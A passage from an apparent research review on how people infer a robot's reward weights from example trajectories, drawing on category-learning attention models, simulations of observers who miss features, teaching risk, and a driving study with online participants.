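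The salient-change rule gives each feature its own threshold δᵢ, whereas τ is a single threshold for the whole trajectory. A passenger may be quick to notice gaps and slow to notice braking, which no single value of τ can describe. If she overlooks differences in braking of up to 5 metres per second, the merge does not let her rule out the late-braking car, because the difference there is only 4. She needs a scene in which the two cars' braking would differ by more than 5 metres per second, and more examples about gaps cannot replace it.

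Thresholds and down-weighting also predict different effects of repetition. If the observer multiplies her belief by e^(−λd) with λ = 1, one viewing of the merge raises her belief in the true weights from 0.25 to 0.58, and a second raises it to 0.73. With enough repetitions she would rule out the late braker, even though the two paths are only half a metre apart on average. Under a threshold, repeated viewing never reveals a difference that she cannot see. Down-weighting therefore suits someone who makes random errors of judgement, and a threshold suits someone whose eyes or attention miss the difference.

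### What counts as a change

All the rules so far compare the robot's trajectory with what each candidate predicted. The observer could more simply compare each example with the previous one, or with a neutral trajectory, such as that of a car that holds its speed and lane.

Suppose that a passenger attends to braking and has two candidates left. Under one, the car is cautious and slows by 6 metres per second when a lorry pulls in 20 metres ahead, while under the other it is bold and holds its speed. Both cars would slow by 6 metres per second for a lorry 5 metres ahead, and neither would brake on an empty road. The table gives the difference in braking between the two candidates in each situation.

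| What she sees | Compared with the previous example | Compared with a steady car | Compared with the cautious prediction | Compared with the bold prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no braking, after an example with braking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry 20 metres ahead, no braking, after an empty road | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lorry 5 metres ahead, braking, after an empty road | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

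She learns about the weights only from the example with the lorry at 20 metres, because the cautious car would have braked there and this one did not. Comparing the car with a steady car, or with what it did a moment earlier, shows no change in that example. Both comparisons show a change when the lorry is 5 metres ahead, but either candidate would have braked there. If the previous example had included braking, comparing the two would have shown that braking was absent at 20 metres, but it would have shown the same on the empty road, where the absence means nothing. She needs some expectation of what the car will do to recognise when an absence is informative.

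The delivery robot that drives straight through mud when the observer expected a long detour is the same kind of example. Lee and colleagues built a method that chooses examples based on such expectations. The robot arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication* also compares a push with an expectation, which is the planned path that its current weights predict.

The previous example can still help people notice a change. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues chose each example to look as much like the last one as possible, so that a single new patch of mud, say, would stand out as the cause of a new detour. Among equally suitable examples, they chose the least cluttered. A second study, with 108 people, compared these examples with cluttered ones that each looked different from the last. On the hardest tests, people who saw the similar, simple examples found the best path 45 per cent of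 the time, compared with 31 per cent for the others. On easier tests there was no significant difference. Because the study varied similarity and clutter together, it cannot show which helped.

When two scenes differ in only one respect, what the robot did in the first is a good guess at what it will do in the second. Comparing the second example with the first then gives largely the same result as comparing it with what the observer expected. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues kept successive examples similar for every group, including those whose examples they chose to contradict expectations.

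Comparing an example with every candidate's prediction takes a lot of imagination, and Lee and colleagues argue that people tend to consider only a few alternatives. A passenger might consider only the prediction she finds most likely. If she already leans towards the bold car, the lorry at 20 metres will match her expectation, and she won't notice that it rules out the cautious one. She may also not notice when the car doesn't brake, because she wasn't thinking about braking and nothing drew her attention to it, as a sudden stop might have.

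## What does category-learning research say about which features people attend to?

Whether the passenger thinks about braking depends on her selective attention, or how much weight she gives to some features of what she sees at the expense of others. Psychologists have studied selective attention mostly through category learning, in which people learn by trial and error to sort objects into groups. A participant might see a drawing of an insect, guess whether it belongs to group A or B, and then learn the right answer. The experimenter decides which features determine the group, and can then check whether people come to rely on those features.

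### Attention as a set of weights

The generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, assumes that people remember the individual objects they have seen and judge a new object by its similarity to them. The similarity of two objects x and y is

similarity = exp(−c Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the objects' values on feature i, and c sets how quickly similarity falls as objects differ more. The attention weights wᵢ cannot be negative and add up to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. These weights describe the person's attention, not the robot's reward. The probability that the person puts a new object in group B is its total similarity to the members of B that she remembers, divided by its total similarity to all the objects she remembers.

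Suppose she remembers one insect from each group. They have the same legs and antennae, but the one from group A has small jaws (coded 0) and the one from group B has large jaws (coded 1). She now sees another insect that looks exactly like the one from group B. With c = 3, the model gives these results.

| Weight on jaws | Similarity to the A insect | Similarity to the B insect | Probability that she answers B |
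|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If she gives the jaws no weight, the two remembered insects are identical to her, so she can only guess.

Researchers get the weights by fitting the model to people's choices, so the weights could be just a convenient summary of those choices. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, compared such weights with brain scans from two earlier experiments, each with about 20 people. They tried to identify the features of an object on the screen from activity in the visual parts of the brain. The more weight a person's choices implied for a feature such as colour, the more accurately the researchers could tell whether the object was red or green.

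The noise-tolerant rule uses the same exponential, multiplying the observer's belief in a candidate by e^(−λd). If d is the weighted sum of the feature differences between the trajectory she sees and the one the candidate predicts, the multiplier is the similarity of the two trajectories, with λ in place of c. When the car pulled in behind a van, the close follower would have left a gap 5 metres smaller than the car did and slowed 1 metre per second less sharply. The late braker would have left the same gap as the car but slowed 4 metres per second more sharply. Suppose 5 metres of gap and 4 metres per second of braking each count as one unit, and λ = 3. A passenger with a weight of 0.9 on the gap and 0.1 on braking multiplies her belief in the close follower by 0.06 and her belief in the late braker by 0.74. With equal weights, the multipliers are 0.15 and 0.22. Small differences in several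 features add up under this rule, but not under the salient-change rule.

### When one, two or three features matter

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a set of sorting problems that psychologists still use to test their models. Each problem divides eight objects into two groups of four, and the objects vary in three features with two values each. The table shows four of the six types of problem.

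| Object (features 1, 2, 3) | Type I | Type II | Type IV | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | A | A | A | A |
| 0 0 1 | A | A | A | B |
| 0 1 0 | A | B | A | B |
| 0 1 1 | A | B | B | A |
| 1 0 0 | B | B | A | B |
| 1 0 1 | B | B | B | A |
| 1 1 0 | B | A | B | A |
| 1 1 1 | B | A | B | B |

In Type I, the first feature alone determines the group. In Type II, an object belongs to A if its first two features match, so neither feature helps on its own. In Type IV, the majority of the three features determines the group. Types III and V follow a simple rule with exceptions. In Type VI, no feature or pair of features helps, and people more or less have to memorise each object.

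*Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* (Braunlich and Love, 2021) summarises the results, which several later studies have replicated. People make the fewest errors on Type I, more on Type II, more again on Types III, IV and V, and the most on Type VI, so early difficulty roughly follows the number of features a person has to consider. Models with attention weights reproduce these differences well. John Anderson's rational model, a Bayesian learner that forms groups from the statistics of what it has seen, underestimates the differences early in learning. A full Bayesian observer of a robot is likely to be a poor guide to people for the same reason, because considering another feature takes it no extra effort.

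Type IV is the problem closest to a robot with a weighted-sum reward. Suppose a delivery robot's direct route may contain mud, noise and a slope, each with a penalty of 2, and a detour adds 3 steps, each with a penalty of 1. The robot takes the direct route if it would meet at most one hazard, and the detour if it would meet two or three. An observer who sees all eight combinations of hazards has to learn exactly the Type IV grouping. If she attends only to mud, and predicts a detour whenever there is mud, she will be right in six of the eight cases, so she may have little reason to consider the other hazards.

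### How feedback changes the weights

The generalized context model describes a person's attention at one time, and John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) adds how that attention changes with learning. After each prediction, ALCOVE compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts every attention weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A higher weight on jaws would have made the large-jawed insect less similar to the insect from group A, so ALCOVE raises that weight.

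SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, stores clusters of similar objects instead of every object. It starts with as few clusters as possible and adds one when it predicts the wrong group for an object. It gives more weight to features that objects in a cluster share, so features that vary at random within each cluster gradually lose influence.

Both models register every feature of every object before applying the weights, so a feature that has lost its weight can regain it when it becomes useful. A person who has stopped looking at the jaws cannot make the same correction, because when she learns that her answer was wrong, she does not know what the jaws were like.

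### Where people look

Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman tracked people's eye movements as they learned problems of Types I, II, IV and VI. According to Braunlich and Love, people who had learned a problem looked mainly at the features that mattered in it. This suggests that attention affects what information people take in, as well as how they use it when they choose.

Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback during category learning*, studied what people attend to when they learn the right answer. They analysed six eye-tracking experiments from their laboratory, with 505 participants in total. Participants sorted imaginary microorganisms with three features, spaced far enough apart for the eye tracker to tell which feature a person was looking at. After each guess, the screen showed the right answer alongside the same microorganism,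 and participants could study both for as long as they liked.

In all six experiments, people spent less than half of that time on the answer. They looked longer at the features that mattered than at those that did not, even in the tasks where only one of the three mattered. They looked for longer after a mistake, but divided the extra time in much the same way. As they learned, they increasingly moved on without looking at anything useful, especially in the easier tasks. Dolguikh and her colleagues designed these experiments for other purposes and did not vary the feedback, so the data cannot show that looking at a feature caused people to learn about it.

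These results bear on the idea that an unexpected detour would make an observer notice the noise. Errors made people look longer, but on average did not shift their attention towards features they usually neglected. Attention can also narrow without errors. Dolguikh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people continued to look less at irrelevant features after they stopped making mistakes, and even after the experimenters stopped telling them the answers. Other studies have found that attention changes in response to errors, so the evidence on what drives these changes is mixed.

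Braunlich and Love replace attention weights with a series of decisions about where to look. Their model, SEA (Sampling Emergent Attention), simulates a learner who earns 100 points for a right answer and loses 10 for each feature inspected. The simulated learner tends to inspect a feature when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the 10 points.

For an observer of the delivery robot with three hazards, a blind guess is worth 50 points on average. Checking for mud makes her right three quarters of the time, which is worth 65 points after the 10-point deduction for the check. Checking for noise as well does not raise her accuracy by itself, because when mud and noise disagree, the answer depends on the slope. If she looks only one step ahead, she stops after mud. If she plans further ahead, she checks for noise too, and checks the slope only when the first two disagree. She is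 then always right after 2.5 checks on average, for 100 − 25 = 75 points. Braunlich and Love's simulated learner, which planned ahead, also inspected 2.5 features on average in Type IV, whereas people tended to inspect all three.

People also looked more than the model in a harder task with four features. They inspected the two most useful features on 80 per cent of trials, the next on 75 per cent and the least useful on 60 per cent. The model's figures were 83, 66 and 17 per cent. It predicted the right order but greatly underestimated how often people inspected the least useful feature. Laboratory participants have only a few features to inspect and nothing else to do, so a passenger may well look at less.

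Where people look also depends on what they have just seen. In an experiment by Mark Blair and colleagues, one of an object's three features showed which of the other two mattered. The 58 per cent of participants who learned the task looked mostly at that feature and the other one they needed. A passenger may likewise attend to gaps between cars on a motorway and to braking near a crossing. She would then learn little about braking from a motorway example, even if she attends to braking elsewhere.

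### How early attention can hide a feature

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that persists despite extensive experience. They identified a trap caused by selective attention and found that people fell into it even when the experiment included measures that should have helped them avoid it.

Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, studied how the trap begins. Participants played beekeepers who could approach or avoid cartoon bees. The bees varied in legs, wings and body pattern, and two of these features determined which bees were dangerous. For example, bees with two legs and a dotted body might be dangerous and all others safe. Approaching a safe bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and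 avoiding a bee earned nothing.

A person who avoids all two-legged bees never gets stung, but she also avoids the striped ones, which are harmless. In a block of 16 bees, with four of each combination of legs and pattern, she earns 8 points instead of a possible 12. If she learns a bee's type only by approaching it, she never finds out that striped two-legged bees are harmless.

Some participants found out every bee's type whether or not they approached it, and others only if they did. Liu and her colleagues also varied the order of the first 24 bees. In one order, the first 18 bees made a single feature look sufficient to tell a bee's type. In another, participants met every kind of safe bee before each encounter with dangerous ones. The table shows the share of each group that followed each rule in a final test, and the rest followed neither.

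| When participants learned the bee's type | Order of the first 24 bees | Used both features | Used one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Mixed | 72% | 5% |
| Always | One feature looks sufficient | 72% | 8% |
| Always | All safe kinds first | 84% | 4% |
| Only after approaching | Mixed | 48% | 21% |
| Only after approaching | One feature looks sufficient | 40% | 43% |
| Only after approaching | All safe kinds first | 54% | 29% |

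The misleading order doubled the share of people who relied on one feature, but only when they could avoid evidence against their rule. The order designed to prevent people from relying on one feature did not reliably help in the main experiment or in two follow-ups. It may therefore be easier to narrow people's attention than to widen it.

Liu and colleagues estimated attention by fitting a version of ALCOVE to people's choices, not by tracking their eyes. The model's predictions correlated with the choices at 0.59. Estimated attention was most uneven in the group that had the misleading order and limited feedback. They cite a supporting eye-tracking study in which the relevant features changed without warning. Children who had spread their attention widely were less likely to miss the change than adults, whose attention was narrower. Wide attention was not enough to learn the rule, though.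 The people who followed neither rule had spread their attention much like the successful learners, but they earned the fewest points.

### Learning which features bring reward

In reward-learning experiments, people choose between objects and win points or money depending on the objects' features. Yael Niv and colleagues have used a model that learns a value for each feature and adds these values to get the object's value. Reward learning is closer to watching a robot than category learning is, because the person has to learn how much features count and not only which group an object belongs to.

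Attention can enter such a model at two points. It can determine how much each feature counts in the choice, and how much the person learns about the feature afterwards:

new value of feature i = old value + α × attentionᵢ × (reward received − reward expected)

where α is a learning rate. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that a person who expected 0.5 receives 1. The value of a feature with attention 0.8 rises by 0.08, and that of a feature with attention 0.1 by only 0.01, although both were present when the reward arrived. In a study by Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues, which Dolguikh and colleagues summarise, people's eye movements while choosing and while seeing the result each helped to predict their performance.

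Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, fitted models of this kind to 29 rats. The rats had to discover whether a light, a sound, their previous choice or its outcome determined which lever brought a reward. The researchers estimated each rat's attention from its head direction. The model in which attention affected both choosing and learning gave the best fit for every rat. The rats tried one simple rule at a time, keeping to each for about 14 trials on average. The researchers conclude that people also test rules one after another.

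Suppose the observer watched only the mud for fourteen viewings, instead of tossing a coin at each viewing to choose between the mud and the noise. After ten viewings, her belief in the true penalties would still be 1/2. There is no reason to expect people watching a robot to stay on one feature for the same number of viewings, but even a weaker habit of doing so would make a short sequence of examples much less useful than the coin-toss model suggests.

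Some evidence points against narrow attention. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, had people choose between coloured shapes whose chances of reward kept changing. People learned about features when colour and shape together predicted an object's value well, and otherwise tended to learn about each object as a whole. A robot's reward is a sum over features, so this result suggests that people would learn about its features. But the models that fitted best updated all of an object's features at once, and Farashahi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people process features in parallel. Their participants had only colour and shape to follow, so they had little need to be selective.

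It is also unclear whether people learn anything about a feature they do not attend to. In *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, participants attended to one side of a display, as instructed, and learned nothing about the icons on the other side, although a reward followed those icons just as often. But in *The role of selective attention in implicit learning*, people used a colour that was irrelevant to their task to find a target faster, and could not report what they had learned. An attention weight of exactly zero may therefore be too strict, although unconscious knowledge that speeds up a visual search may not help a passenger predict what a car will do.

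### What carries over to a robot

None of these experiments showed people a robot choosing a path. A category learner also has to guess before she sees the answer, which an observer of a robot may not do. In the example with three hazards, the robot's choice to take the detour or not works like an answer. But a passenger can watch a car brake without having predicted anything, and then she has no error to learn from. Asking her to predict the car's next move before showing it would bring her closer to the laboratory task.

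The passenger also has to judge features that add up over a whole trajectory, such as closeness to other cars, whereas an insect's jaws are visible at a glance. A car that comes very close for one second can add as much to the total as a car that follows at a moderate distance for ten. If she remembers only the closest moment, she will see a large difference between two trajectories that are equal on this feature. The generalized context model takes a value of each feature for each object as input, and the category-learning experiments do not show what value people take away from a trajectory.

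Considering extra features probably still takes effort when people are learning about a robot. It may take more effort than in category learning, since following several running totals is harder than looking at several parts of a drawing. This effort is one reason to teach a robot's features one at a time. It could also explain why Lee and colleagues' most informative examples taught people no more than the others, although their study did not measure attention.

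The learning trap applies only partly to people watching a robot. They see what the robot does whether or not they expected it, like the participants who always learned the bee's type. Few of those participants fell into the trap, and they did no worse when their first examples could be explained by a single feature. The risk is greater for a passenger who takes the wheel whenever a lorry appears, because she never sees how the car would have handled it. A bystander who never looks at the ground also misses evidence, even though the robot's whole route is in front of him.

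This second kind of avoidance is more likely when features occur together. Experimenters usually vary an insect's legs and jaws independently, but the gaps a car leaves and its braking tend to change together. Once people have found one informative feature, they tend to rely on it and explore others less, which psychologists call the blocking effect. A passenger who can predict the car well enough from its gaps may learn little about its braking until the two stop changing together.

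People may also attend more to features that have everyday names. *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning* cites research by Angela Radulescu and colleagues, who found that language influences both attention and learning from reward. Passengers have everyday words for gaps and braking, but not for the squared deviation from a car's initial speed.

Eye tracking would be harder to interpret with a robot than with drawings. Dolguikh and her colleagues could tell which feature a person was inspecting because each feature had its own place on the screen. A passenger who looks at the lorry ahead could be judging how far away it is, how fast it is getting closer or whether it is about to change lanes, and her gaze would be the same in each case.

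## How much is lost when the observer misses a feature?

Researchers can't easily tell which features a real passenger is missing, but they can simulate passengers who miss a chosen feature and measure how much worse those passengers learn. Huang did this for her simulated car, and Haug and colleagues derived a limit on how much reward a learner can lose by not seeing some features. For Huang's car, the simulations show a large loss and the formula gives a tiny one, because they measure different things.

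### Simulated passengers who ignore braking or turning

Huang simulated the exact observer and the five noise-tolerant ones. She reused the sequences of examples that her algorithm had chosen for observers who consider all five of the car's features, along with a random sequence. Then she made the simulated observers ignore one feature. Some ignored acceleration, so they considered gentle braking and slamming on the brakes equally good. Others ignored turning, so they didn't care about unnecessary lane changes. Huang always kept the other three features, which she considers fundamental to driving.

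These passengers assumed that the car gave the missing feature no weight, as the zero-weight observer assumed for noise. None of their candidates had the car's true weights, so Huang scored them by their belief in the candidate with the true weights on the other four features.

Every sequence, even the random one, taught the exact observer the true weights when she considered all five features, but almost none taught her the matching candidate when she ignored a feature. A hypothetical merge shows why. The car can either slow down gently and merge behind a van or speed up sharply and merge in front of it.

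| Manoeuvre | Penalty from the four features she considers | Acceleration (0 to 1) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Merge in front | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

With a weight of −0.1 on acceleration, the car merges behind. The matching candidate predicts a merge in front, and under that candidate the manoeuvre the passenger sees falls 0.02 short of the best one. The exact rule allows no shortfall, so she permanently eliminates the matching candidate. In Huang's simulations, the car's trajectory differed from the matching candidate's prediction in 50 per cent of the example environments, whichever feature the passenger ignored. If each example had an even chance of eliminating the matching candidate, the candidate would survive four examples with probability 1/16.

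The noise-tolerant observers also learned much less. When they noticed all five features, each learned best from the sequence chosen for her own way of updating, but this no longer held. Huang suggests that the loss is so large because none of the five features is redundant, so the others cannot make up for the missing one. She shows the final beliefs as shades of grey instead of numbers, so it is hard to tell how much worse each observer did.

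The 50 per cent figure probably overstates how often a passenger would notice a difference. Huang treated two trajectories as the same only if they matched in every state, so braking slightly earlier counted as a difference. The type of manoeuvre changed less often, in 21 per cent of the environments for passengers who ignored acceleration and 14 per cent for those who ignored turning. The algorithm also tends to select environments in which candidates disagree, and a small omission is more likely to matter there than on an ordinary road.

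Huang's score can also fail to reflect a loss, because it measures the passenger's belief in the weights rather than her predictions. A passenger who became certain of the matching candidate would get a perfect score but still expect a different trajectory from the car's in half of these environments.

### Passengers who consider too many features

A passenger may also consider a feature that has no effect on the car's reward. Huang simulated this by removing either acceleration or turning from the reward and choosing new examples for observers who considered only the remaining four features. Her simulated passengers considered all five features, but they learned as well as passengers who considered only those four.

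This result depends on lenient scoring. When the car's reward gave no weight to turning, Huang counted a candidate as correct if it had the right weights on the other four features, whatever its weight on turning. A passenger's score was her belief in the correct candidate she found most likely.

Suppose that a passenger has the following beliefs after seeing all the examples.

| Weights on the other four features | Weight on turning | Her belief |
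|---|---|---|
| Right | −5 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0 (the truth) | 0.1 |
| Wrong | various | 0.2 |

Her score is 0.7, although she gives the truth a probability of only 0.1. She expects the car to avoid changing lanes, so she will be surprised when it overtakes. She could end up with such beliefs because the algorithm chose the examples for someone who never thought about turning, and had no reason to show that turning doesn't matter. Huang acknowledges that in practice it may matter which of the correct candidates a person learns.

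A stricter test would count only the candidate with a weight of zero on turning, or ask the simulated passengers to predict the car's path in new environments. Without such a test, the simulations don't show that extra features are harmless.

### Did real participants overlook braking?

Huang used her simulations to interpret her driving study, in which people watched example videos of the car. They learned best from the examples chosen for an observer who uses the average physical distance and a cut-off. The same sequence worked best for simulated passengers who ignored acceleration, so Huang infers that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too. She finds this plausible because people feel a car braking much more clearly than they see it in a video, and she expects they would notice acceleration in a simulator with force feedback.

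The argument from video is reasonable, but the match between the simulation and the study is weak evidence. The match rests mainly on which sequence came first, and the differences between the distance measures in the study were only marginally significant. The sequences based on physical distance were also the most robust in the simulations without a missing feature, so they might have come first even if every participant had noticed acceleration.

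The participants may instead have relied partly on remembered examples, since the models that allowed for this fitted their ratings better and did not assume that anyone had missed a feature. Huang also does not report asking the participants what they had noticed.

### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues study a learner who tries to imitate a teacher but sees only some of the features that determine the reward. They define a number, the teaching risk, from the true weights and from what the learner can see. If she simply misses certain features, it is

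ρ = √(sum of the squared weights of the features she misses) / √(sum of all the squared weights)

If the list of weights is treated as an arrow, the denominator is the arrow's length. Dividing the weights by it gives the unit weight vector, an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. The teaching risk is the length of the part of that unit arrow that the learner cannot see. It is 0 if the features she misses have no weight, and 1 if all the weight is on them.

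The delivery robot has penalties of 3 for mud, 1 for noise and 1 for each step, so its weight vector has length √(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.32. The teaching risk is 1/3.32 ≈ 0.30 for a learner who misses the noise and 3/3.32 ≈ 0.90 for a learner who misses the mud.

The definition also covers learners who see mixtures of features. A learner might perceive only the sum of mud and noise, for example, and then she could not see any change that adds mud and removes the same amount of noise. The general formula finds the direction among all the changes invisible to her in which the reward changes fastest:

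ρ = the largest value of θ · v, where v has length 1 and the learner cannot see any change in the direction v

Here θ is the unit weight vector.

### When the best behaviour is the riskier one to show

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. A robot is equally likely to start in any cell and moves one cell left or right each step. From left to right, the cells have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to move right and then alternate between the last two cells.

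The learner sees only whether she is in the central cell. She copies the teacher by visiting that cell equally often, on average across the starting positions. But a policy that moves left and then alternates between the first two cells visits the central cell just as often, so she may learn that one instead. If the teacher demonstrates a worse policy, which moves to the central cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right, the learner may again learn the mirror image. The table gives the average reward per step once each policy has settled into its pattern.

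| Policy the teacher demonstrates | If she copies it correctly | If she learns the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy (last two cells) | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Safer policy (centre and the cell to its right) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The worst case is better if the teacher demonstrates the safer policy. The average is no better, because a learner who chose between the two mirror images at random would earn zero on average whichever policy the teacher demonstrated. The teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value, because the only feature the learner sees has zero weight in the reward.

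Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) later tested the idea of fitting demonstrations to the learner in a wider range of cases. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, they simulated learners with their own preferences, which could come from a mismatched view of the world. Teachers who took those preferences into account achieved significantly better results than teachers who ignored them.

The advice changes if the learner wants to understand the robot rather than copy it. Suppose an observer who sees only the central cell uses the exact rule to infer that cell's weight, and watches the best policy from every starting cell. A robot with a positive weight on the centre would stay near it, and one with a negative weight would not cross it on the way from the left, so she correctly concludes that the weight is zero. If she watches the safer policy instead, she cannot rule out a positive weight, because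 a robot with one would behave the same way. Examples that protect an imitator from the worst outcome can therefore be worse at teaching an observer the robot's objective.

### The limit on lost reward

*Theorem 1* in the paper turns the teaching risk into a guarantee. For a learner who matches the teacher closely on the features she sees,

loss in true reward < ε/σ + ρ × D

The loss is the difference between the teacher's reward and the learner's, measured with the unit weight vector. ε limits how far the learner's feature totals can be from the teacher's, as the learner sees them. σ is the smallest factor by which the learner's view scales a difference she can see, and it equals 1 if her view only leaves out some features. D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. All the totals are averages over possible outcomes, with later steps counting for less.

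The proof divides the difference between the teacher's and the learner's feature totals into a part the learner can see and a part she cannot. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, and because the weight vector has length 1, it changes the reward by less than ε/σ. The hidden part has length at most D and, by the definition of ρ, changes the reward by at most ρ per unit of length.

If the learner sees every feature, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out this case, which is the usual argument for imitating an expert's feature totals. Matching the totals closely guarantees nearly the same reward, even if the learner is wrong about the weights.

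Haug and colleagues tested the limit on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature. They gave simulated learners randomly chosen views of these features and had them imitate an optimal policy. The learners' results varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theorem suggests. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and the researchers call the limit overly conservative. Learners did particularly well when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because they then needed to know about only one distant rewarding place.

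### Why the two measures disagree about the car

Huang's weights are −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5, which form a vector of length about 64.01. For a passenger who misses acceleration, the teaching risk is 0.1/64.01 ≈ 0.0016. By this measure, acceleration seems hardly to matter, although ignoring it changes half of the trajectories.

This is partly because the teaching risk depends on the units of the features, and Huang left closeness on its own scale. If she had multiplied every closeness value by 64 and given closeness a weight of −1, every trajectory would have the same reward and the car would drive the same way, but the teaching risks would change.

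| Missing feature | Teaching risk with Huang's weights | Teaching risk with closeness rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the other car | 0.9998 | 0.66 |
| Acceleration | 0.0016 | 0.066 |
| Deviation from the initial speed | 0.016 | 0.66 |
| Turning | 0.0016 | 0.066 |
| Distance from the goal | 0.0078 | 0.33 |

The risk of missing acceleration is about 42 times higher in the last column. The limit on the loss still holds because D also changes with the units, but ρ is therefore not very informative without D.

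Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, made a similar objection to Abbeel and Ng's method, that a learner can match the expert closely in one set of units and badly in another. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1. An expert has totals of 0 and 1, and a learner has totals of −0.1 and 1, so their rewards are 1 and 0.9. If the true scale of the first feature is 100 times larger, the learner's reward is −9, while the expert's is still 1.

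A simpler limit does not depend on the units of closeness. Acceleration runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of −0.1, so it contributes at most 0.1 to the difference in reward between two trajectories. Someone who drove according to the matching candidate would therefore lose at most 0.1 in reward compared with the car.

The loss has such a limit only because acceleration has a limited range. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out relevant features can have arbitrarily bad results.

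Changing the units would not remove all of the disagreement, because the teaching risk concerns lost reward and Huang's percentages concern changed behaviour. A feature with a small weight can change the car's choice only where the other features leave two options almost equal. Ignoring it then loses little reward, but the two options may look very different. In the invented merge, a driver who merged in front would lose only 0.05, but a passenger who expects the car to do so is wrong about the whole manoeuvre. The similar rewards don't help a passenger who braces for a sharp burst of speed and feels the car slow down instead.

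Acceleration and turning also have the same weight and therefore the same teaching risk, but ignoring them changed the type of manoeuvre in 21 and 14 per cent of the environments, respectively. The difference may be due to chance, since Huang's sequences contained a few dozen examples at most. In general, though, how often a missing feature leads to wrong predictions depends on the environments as well as the weights. The teaching risk of missing the mud is 0.90 for the delivery robot, but on a clean floor, ignoring mud never causes the observer to make a mistake.

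A small teaching risk doesn't stop an exact observer from eliminating the matching candidate either. Haug and colleagues also prove that if the risk is small, the truly best behaviour looks nearly the best to the learner under some set of weights on the features she sees. For the passenger who ignores acceleration, the matching candidate is such a set, and under it the car's trajectory falls short by at most 0.1. She still eliminates the candidate if she tolerates no shortfall. An observer who uses the reward difference with a cut-off of 0.1 would always keep it, but might also keep many wrong candidates.

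One reviewer of the paper by Haug and colleagues asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk in practice, since it requires the true weights, which inverse reinforcement learning is usually used to find. A robot that teaches people about itself already has its own weights, but it doesn't know what the person watching it can't see. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows this, and use the teaching risk to choose which feature to tell the learner about.

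## Did showing every type of behaviour help people in the driving study?

If a robot cannot tell which features a person is missing, showing her a wide range of its behaviour might make up for it. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by making sure that people who watched their simulated car saw every type of manoeuvre at least once, which is strategy coverage. They did not try feature coverage, which means choosing examples so that each of the car's reward features visibly matters in at least one.

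### The car and the test

The car drives on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. It always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive forward. The environments vary in the car's goal (2 options) and in the other vehicle's lane (3), distance from the car (16), starting speed (13) and pattern of speed changes (17), which makes 21,216 environments. They fall into four classes with two strategies each.

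| Class | Situation | Environments | The car's two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The other vehicle is in the right lane, where the car has to go | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | The other vehicle is ahead in the car's lane | 1,768 | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | The other vehicle is behind in the car's lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
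| Other | The car reaches its goal without interacting | 14,144 | Merge, or drive on |

The weights on the car's five reward features were the same in every environment. The algorithm chose one sequence of examples for the exact observer and one for each of the five noise-tolerant observers. The exact observer's sequence contained one example, and each of the others contained at most eight.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them one of the six sequences. At the end they asked participants what the car's two possible goals were and excluded the 30 who answered wrongly, leaving 161.

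After seeing the examples, participants were tested on six new situations, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each, they saw four trajectories, two for each strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. The researchers used multiple choice because people can't write down a list of weights and find it hard to drive like someone else. They left out situations in which the wrong options earned almost as much reward as the right one.

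Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their confidence score is this rating if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong. A person who guesses among the four options is wrong three times out of four, so she averages −3 if she always reports a confidence of 6, but −0.5 if she always reports 1. A higher score can therefore reflect caution as well as knowledge. Huang and colleagues say that accuracy alone gave similar results when they compared the noise-tolerant observers.

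### Chosen examples against random ones

The group that learned best saw the sequence based on average physical distance and a cut-off. It did better than the exact observer's group (p = 0.025, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sequences were equally effective). Most of the other noise-tolerant sequences did not do much better than the exact observer's single example.

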